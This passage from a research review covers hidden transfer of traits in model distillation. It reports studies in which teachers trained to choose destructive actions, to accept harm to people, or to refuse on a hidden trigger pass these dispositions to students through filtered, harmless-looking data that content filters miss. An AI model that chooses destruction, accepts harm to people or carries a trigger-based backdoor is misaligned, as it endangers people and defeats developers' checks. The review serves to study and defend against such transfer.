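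That estimate is imprecise, because three training runs gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the plan-only test. The rate also depends on how many harmless options an agent has. With only one, even the untrained model chose destruction 77.2% of the time. Students still seldom destroyed anything when the prompt forbade it. After training, they behaved worse by default in unclear situations, which a test of harmful requests would probably miss.

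### Correct answers from harm-accepting teachers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) comes closest to how developers ordinarily use distillation. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3 32B to accept harm to people when that served its goals, and another to avoid such harm. Both copies and the unaltered model answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three answered correctly and trained student models on those answers, which contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The students came from different model families or generations than the teachers.

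To test the students, Tang and Yen used scenarios in which an AI manager can reach its target only by accepting a stated risk of injury to people. Harm avoidance is the percentage of scenarios in which the model turns the harmful option down:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

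The students of the two altered teachers ended up 27.7 and 23.5 points apart, although they learned from correct answers to the same questions. The order was the same for a third student, Ministral 8B. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite showed little difference between teachers. A smaller contrast between the Mistral teachers is unlikely to fully explain the weaker effect, since they differed in harm avoidance by 27 points, compared with 31 for the two Qwen teachers.

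The students didn't differ consistently on tests of harmful requests. Students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied slightly less often than those of the unaltered one. But the altered teachers themselves refused about as often as before, so their students had almost no loss of refusals to inherit. The results therefore aren't evidence that such a loss can't pass from teacher to student.

Preference training reduced the effect without removing it. After DPO on general safety data, harm avoidance rose to 65.5% in the Granite student with the harm-accepting teacher and 72.5% in the one with the unaltered teacher, narrowing the gap between them from 16.6 points to 7.0. The gap between the Qwen2.5 students narrowed only from 14.6 points to 12.8. Supervised training on safety data cut harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students.

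### A habit that sampled text didn't pass on

Some of a teacher's habits appear only under a particular condition. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained Qwen3 and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The students, which were the same size as their teachers or smaller, came from the same two families. They learned either from text the teacher had written or by matching its probabilities for the next token. The training material was either lists of numbers or answers to everyday questions. These are the average refusal rates when the trigger was present:

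| Student's training | Refused triggered requests |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Number lists, sampled text | 2.1% |
| Everyday answers, sampled text | 1.3% |
| Number lists, probabilities | 9.9% |
| Everyday answers, probabilities | 31.0% |

The teachers refused almost 100% of triggered requests. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.7% on average, no more than untrained models, while those trained on probabilities refused 20.5%. The highest rate for any student was 85.5%.

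Probability matching passes on even unlikely continuations that never appear in the sampled text, so it can transfer traces of a habit that no text filter would find. The 85.5% result also used a trigger made of words common in the training questions, so the student had repeatedly seen parts of the trigger, though never the whole habit.

Knowledge transferred more easily than the conditional refusals did. The smallest Qwen student's score on new questions from a school science test rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after it learned from number lists written by a teacher that had trained on that test. The score fell to 47.4% when the lists came from a control teacher without that training. On a harder science test, the number lists raised the same student's score by only 1.5 points more than the control teacher's lists did, a difference of about three questions. Most of the results come from a single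 training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

### What transfer seems to depend on

A shared base model helps transfer most, and may be nearly necessary when the training data are number lists. Text in ordinary language can carry behaviour between model families. When Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on the destructive Llama teacher's plans, its rate of destructive choices averaged 25.5%, up from 16.2% before training. Two runs ended far above the original rate and one far below it, at 3.6%, so this result alone is weak evidence. *Imprinting* provides stronger evidence, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues, who found transfer across models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

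Transfer between unrelated models may be a different phenomenon from the transfer in the owl experiments. Models that share no weights still share a language, so the teacher's choice of words can carry meaning for both. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) point out that associations with the trait survived the filtering in Draganov's data, where an auditor could find them. If that is typical, much of the transfer between model families comes from the student copying faint traces of the trait in the text. However, Gisler and colleagues also report that traits passed through faithful paraphrases whose content they had strictly controlled.

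The breadth of a trait also matters, because a general disposition slightly changes many of the teacher's choices, while a habit tied to a trigger changes almost none when the trigger is absent. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a certain phrase, and its students inherited none of the habit. That teacher had learned its habit less thoroughly than the others, so weak training might explain the failure instead. Still, together with the results for sampled text in *Selective Transfer*, this result suggests that training on a chatbot's answers is a poor way to transfer its rare, conditional behaviour.

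Access to the teacher's probabilities makes transfer easier, at least for such conditional habits. In the trigger experiments, Mansurov and colleagues trained all of their students' weights, so LoRA can't have caused the transfer they found through probabilities. On-policy distillation can pass on a disposition without any text from the teacher. Tang and Yen had students write their own answers, which a teacher only scored. Granite's harm avoidance was 33.4% when the harm-accepting teacher did the scoring and 42.5% when the harm-avoiding one did.

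### What content filters miss

Dang and colleagues supplemented their word filter with a language model that checked the plans for any hint of destruction. It caught all five destructive examples in a small trial but removed only one of 1,200 filtered plans. The students trained on the remaining plans were no less destructive.

The filter itself may have contributed to the transfer. It discarded 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', and it removed some tasks from the data entirely. No remaining plan was suspicious on its own, but the selection as a whole was skewed, and the run that kept the fewest plans seems to have produced the most destructive student. This can't be the full explanation, because transfer still occurred with larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans. Removing the same tasks from a control teacher's data and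 retraining would show how much the selection contributes.

Ignoring particular tokens in training works better than removing whole examples. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that hidden transfer relies on a few divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Ignoring them mostly removed the effect for number lists. Tang and Yen tried the same with their science answers, where about 2% of tokens were divergence tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". This reduced the gap between Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6. Ignoring the same number of random tokens made little difference.

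This method requires a second version of the teacher with a different disposition to find the tokens, and someone who buys answers from a commercial chatbot has no such version. Rewriting the answers with another model is easier, but when Tang and Yen did that, the students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers still differed.

A developer can more easily test the student itself. The test should include unclear situations as well as plainly harmful requests, and use both the system prompt from training and the one planned for release. If the result is bad, training a second student on another source's answers to the same questions would show whether the problem comes from the teacher.

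### Ordinary commercial teachers

Most open chatbots that learned from commercial models, such as the LLaMA students of ChatGPT and GPT-4, had a different base model from their teacher and were trained only on text it generated. DeepSeek's R1 students also had different bases, Qwen and Llama. The number-list experiments are therefore weak evidence about these chatbots. In the experiments that resemble their training more closely, researchers had deliberately made the teachers destructive, harm-accepting or unable to refuse, while companies train the chatbots they sell to be safe.

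If hidden transfer from these teachers is strong, it should often make students more cautious, as Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher did. But training on Baize, the dataset of ChatGPT's conversations with itself, only slightly reduced LLaMA 7B's toxicity on hateful prompts. Any caution ChatGPT passed on through those harmless conversations left most of that toxicity in place. The comparison can't rule out a small effect, since instruction tuning could have raised toxicity while the teacher's influence lowered it.

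An unaltered model can still shift a student's behaviour considerably. In Tang and Yen's rewriting experiment, ordinary instruction-tuned models rewrote an unaltered teacher's answers. The Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance fell 14.5 points from its level before distillation when Ministral was the rewriter and rose 18.6 points when Granite was, a difference of 33 points. The other two students varied less, and the experiment doesn't show which features of the rewritten text were responsible.

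The conditions for strong hidden transfer are more likely to occur in the open-model community. Someone could download a Llama chat model, remove its refusals, and use it to write harmless-looking training data for another copy of the same model. In a similar experiment by König and colleagues, student models lost a substantial share of their safety when the teacher had lost nearly all of its own. Other developers could see this risk before training on a dataset if its documentation named the exact model that wrote the answers and any changes made to that model.
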